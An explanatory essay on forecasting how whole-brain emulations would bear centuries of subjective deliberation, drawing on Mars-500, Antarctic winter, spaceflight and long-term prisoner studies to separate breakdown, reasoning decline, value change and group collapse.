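# Using isolation studies to predict how emulated minds would bear centuries of deliberation

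## What is to be predicted, and for what kind of mind

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, economists and AI researchers have discussed the idea for decades, partly because the software could run faster than the brain it copies. An emulated person could live through years while a few hours pass for everyone else. "Subjective time" is time as the emulated person experiences it, and the "speed-up" is the number of subjective years that pass in one outside year.

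Some people propose to settle what humanity should value in the long run by having an emulated person, or a group of them, think about the question for centuries, and then acting on the conclusion. A deliberator here means an emulated person with that job. Whether the conclusion deserves any trust depends partly on how a human mind bears that much time with so little company, which no one has ever tried. The nearest evidence comes from crews sealed off from the world on practice space missions, for up to 520 days, and from prisoners who have spent decades in isolation. Before using those findings to forecast how an emulation would fare, a forecaster has to specify what to predict.

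### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that work, while an emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A chatbot trained on someone's letters might pass for that person in conversation, but it would be a simulation. The isolation studies apply only to emulations, because if something in the brain makes lonely people deteriorate, a faithful copy of the brain contains it too. If the chatbot kept writing cheerful letters for 300 years, that would not be evidence about how people would fare.

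Their minimum for a brain emulation is nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses connecting them, the different cell types, and activity at the timescale on which neurons fire. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

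Emulating an insect brain is much closer than emulating a human one. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body in a physics engine. The replica has 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit where one of the 2025 survey's co-authors is an investigator, reports scientists' estimates as of May 2026. They still put a full emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human one probably a few decades away.

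A newer project, launched by Stanford University in November 2026, aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, though it is further from emulating a person than the name suggests. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A model fitted to a hundred people is not a copy of any one of them, and the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields rather than the activity of single neurons.

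Memory matters more to a forecast about centuries than anything else the fly lacks. A mind that deliberates for 300 years has to keep remembering what its earlier arguments established, so the model needs learning rules that stay faithful for all that time. Existing recordings of brain activity last minutes to hours, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Small errors in the learning rules could build up over subjective decades, and an observer might be unable to tell the result from madness or a change of heart. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" even over long timescales. The forecast assumes an emulation that meets this definition, and covers only what would then happen to the person. Anyone who uses it has to add a separate allowance for bad copying, which nobody can yet estimate.

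### Why anyone wants centuries of thought

The most explicit case comes from work on AI safety. Nobody knows how to write down human values correctly as a goal for a very powerful AI system. An alternative, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", is to specify a procedure that would find the right values and have the system pursue whatever the procedure yields. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano turned this into a precise definition.

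The construction begins with a large body of data about one person, such as brain scans, and defines the person mathematically as the program that best explains the data. It then puts that program in an imaginary setting with a computer of unlimited power and lets it work for as long as it likes. At the end the imagined person outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The person can make the number depend on anything, including the AI's own conduct, so in effect the person's final judgement becomes the AI's goal. In a shorter summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), Christiano describes the approach as adopting whatever values the emulated person eventually decides on.

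Nobody has to run any of this. The AI only has to reason about what the person would conclude, much as a mathematician can prove things about a calculation too long to carry out. But the goal is only as good as the conclusion, so whoever adopts it is still betting that a person who thought for that long would not go badly wrong along the way, and the AI would have to make the same prediction in order to act. Christiano did not consider the scheme an adequate solution to controlling AI. Its merit was that it was the first exact goal, to Christiano's knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

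One reader of the summary objected that someone who is kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of their life on a single moral question may well grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Copying their brain into a computer, the reader argued, would change none of that. Christiano replied that the person in the actual proposal has unlimited computing power, and would probably begin by making an extremely pleasant place to work and then a community to share it, made up of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulated Earths.

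It is a fair reply to the box, but the person starts out alone and has to create their own companions. Another reader doubted that anyone could organise a productive society of emulations while also keeping their own values steady. Others raised the risks of total control over one's surroundings. Designing a world from nothing might change the designer's character, and the designer might slide into "wireheading", which means arranging one's own pleasure directly instead of getting on with the task. Christiano added his own worry that the person, on discovering that they exist only in a hypothetical, might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

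A different sort of critic rejected the whole approach. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano's summary, mocks the idea of researchers spending 500 subjective years in cyberspace. It objects that the approach leaves the hard part, working out what people value, to a technology that will probably arrive after non-human AI, and it recommends studying human decision-making directly instead. The objection about timing has force because human emulation is decades off, but it concerns whether to wait for emulations rather than how they would fare.

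A second motive is the "long reflection", a proposed period, after humanity has got past its most pressing dangers, in which people would think carefully about what to do with the future before doing anything irreversible. At ordinary speed that could take generations, and someone would have to keep the world stable throughout. Fast emulations might do much of the thinking in a few months. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists taking part in a long reflection, or providing a "ground-truth" for human values, among the longer-term uses of emulations, then sets these aside to ask whether emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI less dangerous. Recent plans with that more urgent aim would upload a few carefully chosen people early, as a safer route than building an alien intelligence, and leave them to work out their values once the danger has passed. Even if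 nobody intended it, fast uploads who were still working out their values could end up deliberating for centuries of subjective time.

### Three hundred years in 110 days

The running example is a deliberation of 300 subjective years at a speed-up of 1,000. It takes about 110 days of outside time, so a government could start the run in May and read the conclusion in August. For the emulated minds, it would last more than twice as long as the longest documented human life.

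The hardware would be formidable. Zanichelli and colleagues put human-scale modelling at about 10 exaflops, or 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations per second. If that figure buys ordinary speed, a speed-up of 1,000 needs about 10<sup>22</sup> for each mind. Supposing someone pays for it, a psychological problem comes with the purchase. Any wait for the outside world grows by the same factor as the speed:

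subjective wait = outside wait × speed-up

An outsider who takes one hour to read a message, think and answer has kept the deliberator waiting 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

| What happens outside | Outside time | Subjective time at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| Someone speaks one sentence | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Someone answers a message | 1 hour | 42 days |
| Someone sleeps | 8 hours | 11 months |
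| An office closes from Friday evening to Monday morning | 64 hours | 7.3 years |
| The whole run | 110 days | 300 years |

So live conversation is impossible, and letters are slow. An outside team that worked around the clock and answered one message an hour could send about 2,600 replies in the whole 300 years, fewer than nine a year. One person keeping office hours would manage about two a year. News is also infrequent, since a new issue of a daily paper arrives every 2.7 years. The deliberator's friends outside age less than four months over the 300 years, so they change little while the deliberator lives through four lifetimes.

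In the studies of crews and prisoners, "isolation" means being cut off from ordinary contact with other people, alone or in a small group, by someone who seals a hatch or locks a cell door. A fast emulation would be isolated even with an open line to the entire outside population, because everyone on the other end would be too slow for ordinary contact. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* touches on this when it describes an uploaded human as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity, though the worry there is about the power.

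The obvious remedy is to slow the emulations down for visits, but this lengthens the run. An hour's talk at ordinary speed takes an hour of outside time. One such talk per subjective year adds 300 hours, about twelve and a half days, to the 110-day run. One a month adds 150 days, which more than doubles its length, and one a week adds over 650. People who want the answer quickly will be tempted to cut the calls, which would increase the isolation. The other remedy is company at the same speed, but companions who also run at 1,000 times ordinary speed share the isolation, as the other members of a crew do.

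Speed also gives overseers less time to notice trouble. The deliberator passes 520 days, where the mission evidence stops, about twelve and a half hours into the run. Overseers who start the run in the morning and go home for the night would return to someone who has been isolated longer than any mission crew in those studies.

### Four outcomes that "staying sane" runs together

People who discuss these schemes tend to ask whether the emulated person would go mad, but this is one of at least four questions, and their answers can differ.

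Mental breakdown means psychosis, severe depression, or any other condition that a clinician would recognise and that stops the deliberator from working. It can be temporary, and someone who spends two of the 300 years in a deep depression and then recovers may still reach as good a conclusion as they would have otherwise.

People can lose reasoning ability without any illness. A deliberator in year 150 might sleep well, enjoy the garden and pass any psychiatric interview, yet answer every new argument with one of the same dozen replies and no longer notice when a reply does not fit. Checks on mood or contact with reality would not detect this, but a comparison with the person's own earlier work on equally difficult problems might.

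Value change is a lasting shift in what a person cares about, whether or not it comes from good reasoning. Suppose the deliberator stays lucid and sharp, but over two centuries comes to care about the beauty of the theory and the few companions who understand it, and hardly at all about the billions of people outside who will have to live with the result. A doctor would find nothing wrong. The reader's example of the kidnapped thinker who answers out of spite is also a case of a sound mind giving a bad answer. Christiano's pleasant surroundings might prevent the spite without preventing the slow loss of interest in outsiders.

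Value change is also the hardest outcome to score, because some change is the purpose of the deliberation. The deliberator cannot settle whether a change was an improvement, since they will judge it by their new values and approve. A forecaster therefore has to say in advance which changes would count as failures. One rule would count a change as a failure if it was caused by something other than a reason, such as boredom, loneliness or the wish to please a companion. Another would count any change that the person at the start would still reject after hearing the whole argument for it. The two rules disagree in some cases, such as when loneliness leads someone to a new value that they would have accepted at the start if they had heard the argument for it. Forecasters who use different rules are therefore predicting different things.

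The last outcome, collapse of a group, is the loss of its ability to deliberate, and it can happen without any member failing. Ten healthy, clever people with their values intact can split into two camps that stop speaking, defer to whoever argues longest, or agree on something in year 90 because they are tired of the subject.

A usable forecast gives the chance that each of the four outcomes has happened by subjective time *T* (300 years in the running example), for a stated kind of mind under stated conditions. The outcomes can overlap, since a breakdown in one member may be what splits the group, so the chance that at least one happens is not simply the sum of the four chances. The chance that none happens is at most the chance of escaping the most likely one, and at least one minus the sum of the four. If each outcome had a 10% chance (an invented figure), the chance of avoiding all four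 would be between 60% and 90%. A 90% chance of "staying sane" is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of avoiding all four, which may be far lower if reasoning or values are more fragile than sanity.

### Choices that alter the answer

The example specifies the time involved but not the conditions. Whoever designs the run chooses several of those conditions, and each one changes which evidence applies.

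A forecast must first specify how many minds will deliberate. A single deliberator cannot suffer the collapse of a group, but has nobody to notice when a favourite argument has gone stale. Ten deliberators do 3,000 years of thinking in total over the same 110 days, but they have to get on with one another. Copies of one deliberator, which are also useful for testing, make unusual companions because they share every memory and blind spot up to the moment of copying. Christiano's scheme begins with one person alone, for however long that person takes to make others, so a forecast for it needs a solitary stage and a social one.

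How often an emulated person can talk with outsiders depends on the arithmetic above. The designer can choose yearly or monthly calls, and whether outsiders may only answer questions or may also raise doubts of their own. Outsiders provide a check on value change as well as comfort, because their own values have not drifted. But yearly calls may not feel much like friendship to the emulated person, who has lived a year since the last call while the outsider has lived a week.

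Eon's fly has a simulated body, but a human brain expects much more from its body than a fly's brain does, including breath, hunger, tired legs and the sight of other people's faces. An emulation without any of this would be closer to someone in a sensory-deprivation tank than to a prisoner. If an emulation does have a simulated body, the designer decides whether that body ever gets tired, ill or old.

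Pausing an emulation does not rest it, because a paused mind experiences nothing and resumes exactly as weary as it was. The schedule therefore has to include subjective time for recovery. Eight hours of sleep a night leaves 200 waking years out of the 300, and nobody thinks about ethics for every waking hour. Even ample rest may not be enough, since the economist Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after perhaps one or two subjective centuries.

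The remaining choice is whether the deliberator may stop. A mind that works as a human mind does may well have the moral standing of one, which is reason enough to let it stop. The choice also affects the forecast, because evidence from volunteers on practice missions fits better if the deliberator may stop, and evidence from prisons fits better if it may not. Stopping might mean pausing, returning to ordinary speed or ending for good, and people would not use the three equally often. Whichever form is allowed, the deliberator needs to be able to do it unaided, since help that an outsider sends within an hour would arrive six weeks later in the deliberator's time. If people may leave, those who remain at the end are the ones the life happened to suit. If a hundred deliberators began and ten finished, the ten might be in excellent health, but their conclusion would reflect the values of people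 who like living in a small room with the same few companions for 300 years.

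## Gathering the mission data, which end at 520 days

Mars-500 is the longest practice mission, or "analogue mission" as space agencies call it, that any crew has completed. Six men lived in a sealed habitat in Moscow for 520 days, from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011, because a return trip to Mars would take about that long. Volunteers on analogue missions may stop whenever they like, but all six stayed to the end. The mission lasted about half of one per cent of the 300 years in the running example.

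### Six men in a sealed habitat

Most of what outsiders know about the crew's state of mind comes from weekly tests by Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), reported in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*. Three of the men were Russian, two came from the European Space Agency and one was Chinese. They were 27 to 38 years old and had trained together. They worked a five-day week of maintenance, experiments and exercise in a space of 550 cubic metres. According to *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*, they could reach the outside only by email or video message, with a delay of up to 20 minutes depending on their simulated distance from Earth. Halfway through, three of them walked on a simulated Martian surface.

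Each week, every man answered 20 questions about symptoms of depression. The researchers had dropped the questionnaire's item on suicidal thoughts out of cultural sensitivity. Each man also rated his mood against 37 adjectives, marked his stress, tiredness and workload on sliding scales, and reported any conflict with a crewmate or with mission control. He also took a three-minute alertness test, pressing a button whenever a counter lit up on a screen. Nobody skipped a session in 74 weeks. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most extreme score possible, and averaged them over each quarter of the mission.

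| Crew average, 0 to 100 | Days 1–130 | Days 131–260 | Days 261–390 | Days 391–520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Total mood disturbance | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Confusion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Workload | 43.2 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 32.0 |

Depression and confusion rose significantly in the second half, but total mood disturbance did not change significantly. The men felt less busy after the first quarter and slept more as the mission went on.

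The researchers anonymized the men as *a* to *f*. Crewmember *e* reported symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks, but his score reached the level of mild depression in only seven weeks out of 74 and moderate depression in one. Crewmember *f* developed insomnia that worsened during the mission, averaged six and a half hours of sleep, and had 64% of the crew's lapses on the alertness test. Together, *e* and *f* reported 85% of the crew's conflicts. The whole crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another.

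Crewmembers *a* and *b* reported no symptoms of depression, but their sleep schedules became abnormal. One slept partly at night and partly in daytime naps, while the other shifted to a day of about 25 hours. For a fifth of the mission, one of them was asleep while the others were awake, or awake while they slept. Only *c* and *d* showed no disturbance of any kind, and the others most often named them as the people they talked to.

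The number of men who had trouble depends on what counts as trouble. None of the six had a breakdown, one reported persistent symptoms of depression, and four had some disturbance of mood, sleep or alertness. A forecaster could justify using any of these counts.

More than one man may have been depressed. Before the mission, each man took a questionnaire that measures how far people shade their answers to make a good impression. On a scale from 0 to 100, *e*, the only man who reported depression, scored 25, and the other five scored between 56 and 81. He was therefore the least inclined to hide depression, and Basner and colleagues say it is unclear whether he was the only one who felt it. A deliberator would have more reason than these men to hide symptoms if admitting them might end the run.

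### A crew average that fits nobody in the crew

Over the whole mission, the crew's depression scores averaged 2.2 out of 100, mostly because of one crewmember, *e*, who averaged 12.1. The other five averaged 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.5. Without *e*, the crew's average is about 0.2.

Making the same mistake with the quarterly figures gives a false picture of how people change over time. Depression scores roughly doubled after the midpoint, but Basner and colleagues attribute the increase largely to *e*, so it doesn't show that people generally become twice as depressed in the second half of a long isolation. If the other five men had scored zero throughout, a rise in his score from about 9 in the first half to about 18 in the second would have been enough to double the average. A flat average can also hide differences between people. Total mood disturbance averaged close to 10 in every quarter,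 but the men's individual averages ranged from 5.0 to 19.6.

The individual scores suggest that whoever is chosen as the deliberator has a large chance of hardly any gloom and a smaller chance of trouble almost every week, whereas the crew average would lead us to expect slight gloom for anyone. Ten different people would probably give a mixture, but ten copies of one person might all be like *d* or all be like *e*. More than half of the variation in the men's self-reports came from stable differences between them, which appeared early in the mission.

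### Polyakov and the two CHAPEA crews

Valery Polyakov, a Russian physician, holds the record for the longest single spaceflight, having spent 437 days on the space station Mir in 1994 and 1995. Researchers tested him 29 times during the flight. He judged simple statements of grammar and logic, searched his memory for letters he had just seen, kept an unstable cursor on target, and did the last two together. His mood and his tracking suffered in the first three weeks and again for about two weeks after landing. In between, both returned to their preflight levels, and he showed no lasting loss when tested six months after landing.

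Polyakov's record is reassuring, but crewmember *d* would have produced one just as good. A single volunteer's record shows that someone can bear 437 days well, but it is very weak evidence of how many people could.

NASA's Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog, or CHAPEA, confines four volunteers to a mock Mars habitat in Houston for 378 days. The first crew finished in July 2024 and the second on 31 October 2026. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes the second crew's stay as having no windows, no sounds from outside and no real-time calls with family and friends. *Crew from NASA’s simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, on "living in captivity of our own free will".

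Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026) reports that the crew then faced two weeks of debriefs. NASA has not yet published psychological scores for the second crew, so for now the mission adds only four completed stays to the evidence. All eight CHAPEA volunteers finished, but so did all six men on Mars-500, including *e*, who had low mood, and *f*, who had insomnia, so a count of who finished can miss such problems.

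Real spaceflights have a similar record. In NASA's evidence review, *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders*, Dev, Whiting and colleagues (2025) found no reported behavioural emergency in space and a relatively low rate of lesser problems on missions of up to six months. They expect problems to become more likely as missions get longer.

### Antarctic winters and the 5.2% figure

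Antarctic studies cover many more people, for shorter stays. In winter, cold and darkness can cut a station off for months, and several countries have studied the staff who remain. The most quoted result, that 5.2% of them develop a psychiatric disorder, comes from *Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica* (Palinkas, Glogower and colleagues, 2004). Fukunishi, Ono and colleagues (2024) repeat the figure in *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, and The Psychologist, a British magazine, rounds it to about 5 per cent.

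The figure counts conditions that meet the criteria of DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time. Mood disorders made up 30.2% of the cases, adjustment disorders 27.9%, sleep disorders 20.9%, personality disorders 11.6% and substance-related disorders 9.3%. These percentages match 13, 12, 9, 5 and 4 cases out of 43, so each is probably based on no more than 13 people.

The 5.2% is a rate per stay, so it has to be divided by the length of the stay to give a yearly rate. It also counts sleep problems, which may not stop a deliberator from working, so it isn't a rate of the mental breakdowns that matter here. Psychosis seems to be much rarer. *Navy Psychiatric Assessment Program in the Antarctic* (1962) reports no documented case in five years of US winter crews, and only six men on the sick list for psychiatric reasons.

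However, a count of diagnoses leaves out a good deal of misery. Fukunishi and colleagues gave Japanese winter staff a depression questionnaire every three months during a stay of about a year. They excluded 16 people who already had at least mild symptoms before leaving. Of the remaining 68, 25 (37%) reached the threshold for mild depression at least once, including eight (12%) who reached the threshold for major depression. A questionnaire score is not a diagnosis, which explains some of the gap between these figures and 5.2%. But the questionnaire may also have missed people, since even monthly questionnaires can miss short acute episodes that pass before the next one, according to *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, a 2026 review. A forecaster should therefore start nearer 37% for the chance of any depressed period, and much lower for the chance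 of an illness that stops work.

Two older American studies cover larger groups. *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights* (Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues) analysed records of 657 men who wintered in Antarctica between 1963 and 1974. Their scores on a list of ten complaints, such as feeling blue, lonely or easily annoyed, rose by about a quarter between early and late winter. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (Palinkas, 1986) compared the hospital admissions of 327 Navy men in the year after their winter with those of a control group. Few studies of isolated crews follow people for that long, but hospital records include only illness serious enough for admission.

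Other studies measured things besides illness. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) tracked the personal values of 12 male astronauts. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) tracked mood and ways of coping in 27 people at the French-Italian Concordia station. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress in spaceflight* (Bell, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much support 64 people on analogue missions felt they were getting.

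| Source | People | Longest stay | Outcome measured | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-500, Basner and colleagues | 6 men | 520 days | Weekly depression, mood, conflict and alertness | Two weeks of tests |
| Polyakov on Mir | 1 man | 437 days | Mood, workload, short mental tests | Tests six months later |
| CHAPEA 1 and 2 | 8 | 378 days | Completion of the stay; scores from the second crew still to come | Two weeks of debriefs after the second mission |
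| Japanese Antarctic staff, Fukunishi and colleagues | 68 | About a year | Depression score every three months | None after return |
| Antarctic diagnoses, Palinkas and colleagues | Winter staff | One stay | Psychiatric disorder, 5.2% | Not part of the rate |
| US Navy winterers, Palinkas | 327 men | One winter | Hospital admissions | One year |
| Concordia, Sandal and colleagues | 27 | About 10 months | Monthly mood, coping and sleep | None after return |
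| Space station, Sandal and Smith | 12 men | 215 days | Monthly personal values and tension | 7 to 10 days after landing |
| Analogue missions, Bell and colleagues | 64 | 240 days | Perceived support and stress | After the longest mission only |

A person-year is one person observed for one year. The 15 people in the top three rows add up to 18 person-years, while a single deliberator in the running example lives through 300. The data in the table from after day 378 come from only seven men and cover about two and a half person-years. Research teams have written many papers about Mars-500, which can make the sample look bigger than it is. *During the Long Way to Mars*, for example, covers mood and hormones in the same six men, so it adds measurements without increasing the number of people studied.

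### Breakdown and group collapse

These studies cover mental breakdown better than any other outcome. Nearly all of them measure mood or illness in some way, and a severe episode would be hard to hide from a crew of six.

The evidence on groups is thinner but still useful. Basner and colleagues recount that in an earlier Moscow simulation, with stays of up to 240 days, one crewmember left on day 63, probably because of a fight at a New Year's party. The crews in that simulation had not trained together. Other groups decline less visibly. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter* reports no change over the winter in several standard scores for depression, anxiety and stress. But the proportion of people who found their team at least moderately cohesive fell from 96% in April to 58% in September, and the proportion who saw at least moderate relationship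 conflict rose from 30% to 73%.

Bell and colleagues also found that participants felt less supported by every source as time went on, and that the decline was steeper for outsiders than for crewmates. These are warning signs of a collapse, but none of the studies tested whether a crew could still settle a hard question together at the end.

### Reasoning over long problems

The tests of mental ability in these studies mostly last minutes. The Mars-500 researchers tested only alertness, and Basner and colleagues warn that other abilities may have changed undetected. Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues gave a broader set of computer tests to 32 people, who became faster without becoming less accurate, but their missions lasted one or two weeks (*Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction*, 2020). Strangman, Sipes and Beven found only 11 published studies of mental performance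 on spaceflights longer than three weeks, covering 42 people (*Human cognitive performance in spaceflight and analogue environments*, 2014).

Short tests like these could not detect someone who answers every new argument with a stock reply. To detect that, researchers would have to give people a problem that takes months, and then a comparable one near the end of the mission.

There are some hints that mood and clear thinking don't always go together. On Mars-500, crewmember *b* reported no symptoms of depression in 74 weeks, but his confusion score averaged 13.2, almost as high as *e*'s 13.8. At Concordia, negative feelings stayed low all winter, but positive feelings dipped in midwinter, as did all four ways of coping that the researchers asked about, including active problem solving. Sandal and colleagues suggest that people had gone into a kind of psychological hibernation, though they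 allow that some may have been reluctant to report distress. If the hibernation is real, a deliberator in that state might do very little good thinking.

### Value change

Data on the astronauts' values come closest to being evidence on this outcome. Before the flight, every 30 days during it, and once after landing, Sandal and Smith gave each man short descriptions of people with different goals and asked how much each person resembled him. Benevolence, meaning care for the people one sees often, fell until about the middle of the mission and then recovered. Power and pleasure became more important to the men and then less so. Two simulation studies in the Mars-500 project had also found a fall in benevolence.

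Universalism, which covers the welfare of all people and of nature, ranked highest and showed no significant trend. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that a deliberator would stop caring about the billions outside, since the concern that weakened was for people nearby. But a seven-month study of twelve men could easily miss a slow drift. It is also easy to rate oneself as caring about humanity, and a person could keep doing so for decades after the concern had stopped affecting any decision.

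The questionnaires don't show why the values changed. In the simulations, pleasure became more important when crews were unhappy with the food, and benevolence became less important when people wanted more privacy. A forecaster who counts any change without a reason behind it as a failure would count both. One who counts only lasting changes might count neither, but if a deliberator wrote the final answer during a temporary change, the answer would still reflect the changed values. The astronauts filled in their last questionnaire seven to ten days after landing, when power still ranked higher than before the flight, so the data don't show whether that change lasted.

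## Gathering the prison data, which run to decades

Prisons are the only places where researchers can find large numbers of people who have been confined for longer than the Mars-500 crew. None of them volunteered, which may explain part of what happens to them, but some have served 20, 30 or 40 years. Most live among other prisoners, and they work, queue and argue with their neighbours. A much smaller number spend about 23 hours a day alone in a cell. The research on prisoners who live among others is fairly good, but it is poor for those in isolation, so a forecaster should not pool the two groups' data.

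### What life-sentenced prisoners find hardest

The best evidence on decades spent among other prisoners comes from *Experiencing long term imprisonment from young adulthood* (Crewe, Hulley and Wright, 2019), a study of people serving life sentences for murder in England and Wales. The three Cambridge criminologists surveyed 313 people and interviewed 147. Everyone in the study had been sentenced at 25 or younger and had to serve at least 15 years before they could be released.

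*Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment* (Hulley, Crewe and Wright, 2015) analysed the answers of the 294 men in the survey. Each man rated 39 problems, such as boredom or the fear of dying before release, on two scales from 1 to 5: how often he had the problem and how hard it was to deal with. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a severity score of up to 25, and gave a 0 for any problem a man never had. A man who often misses his mother (4) and finds it very hard to deal with (5) scores 20 for that problem.

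The men rated missing somebody as the worst problem, followed by worrying about people outside, losing the best years of their lives, and having to follow other people's rules and orders. They rated feeling suicidal last of the 39 problems, and worry about their own mental health third from last.

| Average severity, 0 to 25 | Up to 1/6 of minimum term served (58 men) | 1/6 to 1/3 (100 men) | 1/3 to 2/3 (86 men) | 2/3 to the full term (27 men) | Past the minimum term (20 men) |
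|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing somebody | 19.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Having to follow rules and orders | 16.5 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Feeling that the sentence is too long | 17.1 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Being bored | 12.3 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Mental well-being (several problems combined) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

Problem scores tended to be lower among men who had served more of their sentence, but the differences were mostly small. Only 14 of the 39 problems showed a statistically significant difference between stages, and nearly all of those differences involved the 20 men who were past their minimum term. Among men still within their minimum term, those two-thirds of the way through missed people about as much as those near the beginning. Mental well-being scores showed no trend.

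Three earlier studies, the first in 1978, had used the same questionnaire and found much the same ranking. One covered 18 American men serving life without parole who had been in prison for 20 to 37 years. Suicidal feelings and fear of going mad were among their least severe problems too.

This is encouraging about mental breakdown, but only for the people who could answer the survey. Prisoners learn not to look weak, and two of the earlier researchers suspected that men played down their troubles. The survey also missed everyone who had left prison for a psychiatric hospital. Hulley and colleagues mention in a footnote that about 200 of the just over 1,000 people who fitted their criteria, nearly one in five, had gone to one at some point during their sentence. Some may have been ill before they were convicted, and some stays may have been short, but the figure is far more worrying than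 the survey answers. Nobody can turn it into a yearly rate without knowing how long each person had served.

### From treading water to swimming

*Swimming with the Tide* (Crewe, Hulley and Wright, 2016) draws on interviews to show how people came to bear such long sentences. It describes the first few years as a time of shock, anger and denial. Prisoners said they took one day at a time because they could not think about the whole sentence, which was often longer than their lives so far. One man who was ten years into his sentence called the early period dead time and said he had been treading water. Another said it took five years before the reality hit him, and then he could hardly breathe.

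Prisoners who had served longer had mostly accepted that they would live their lives in prison. They had stopped trying to kill time and were using it, often for education or religion. One man divided his year at the gym, building muscle in winter and trimming down in summer. New prisoners said they had no control over their lives because they did not have the keys, while longer-serving ones talked about controlling their own reactions. Crewe and colleagues call the change "swimming with the tide", meaning that people stopped struggling against a situation they could not alter and used what it offered.

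A deliberator might go through something similar, and if so the worst years would probably come early. Five subjective years pass in less than two days of outside time, so overseers who looked in on the second evening might see someone in despair who would recover by the end of the week. A deliberator would start with a purpose, which many of these prisoners took years to find, but most of the prisoners could look forward to release.

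When the interviewers asked people how they had built a life in prison, most talked about becoming a new person and said little about the relationships they had formed. Some of the changes sound like improvements. People described becoming calmer and facing up to what they had done, and many wanted to help younger prisoners. But these are value changes by the definition used here, and the judgment that they were for the better comes from the people who changed.

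Other changes are harder to welcome. One interviewee's friends told him on a visit that he was no longer himself, and he said that he no longer wanted to be around people. Another said that he didn't really have feelings for people any more. Accounts like these led Hulley and colleagues to dispute how earlier researchers had read the questionnaire. They think that if severity scores stay flat or fall over the decades, the more likely explanation is that coping changes people so deeply that some problems stop hurting, rather than that people learn to cope and are otherwise unharmed. A man who has stopped caring about his friends will score lower on "missing somebody", and so will a man who has learned to live with their absence. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish the two, and the difference matters a great deal for a deliberator whose task is to decide what is good for everyone.

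Jarman (2020), in *Only one way to swim?*, interviewed 18 men serving life for murder at one English prison, including some who were older when sentenced. He found that adaptation varied with a man's age at sentencing and with how much shame his particular offence caused him. The sample is small and Jarman calls the findings exploratory, but age is relevant here because the people in the Cambridge study mourned a life they had expected to have, whereas a deliberator would probably be an established adult leaving behind a career and a family.

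### Why comparing stages is not the same as following people

In the Cambridge survey, the researchers questioned some people near the start of their sentences and others near the end, all at about the same time. The columns of the table above therefore contain different men, and do not show one group growing older.

Survey averages can make it look as though people grow less lonely in prison even when none of them do. Suppose ten people enter prison, eight who rate their loneliness at 10 and two who rate it at 20, and nobody's rating ever changes. The average at the start is 12. If the two loneliest people move to a hospital, the average in a prison survey ten years later would be 10.

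Departures can also push the average the other way. Prisoners who cope well may be released as soon as their minimum term ends, so the men who remain may be those the parole board had doubts about. The 20 men in the last column are therefore an unusual group, and they account for most of the significant differences in the survey.

Another problem is that people at different stages went to prison in different decades. The newest prisoners were eight times as likely as the men past their minimum term to have a minimum of 20 years or more, and 15.5 times as likely to deny their guilt. A new prisoner may feel more aggrieved by his sentence because he has just arrived, because courts have become harsher, or because he says he didn't do it. Researchers cannot tell from the snapshot how much each reason contributes.

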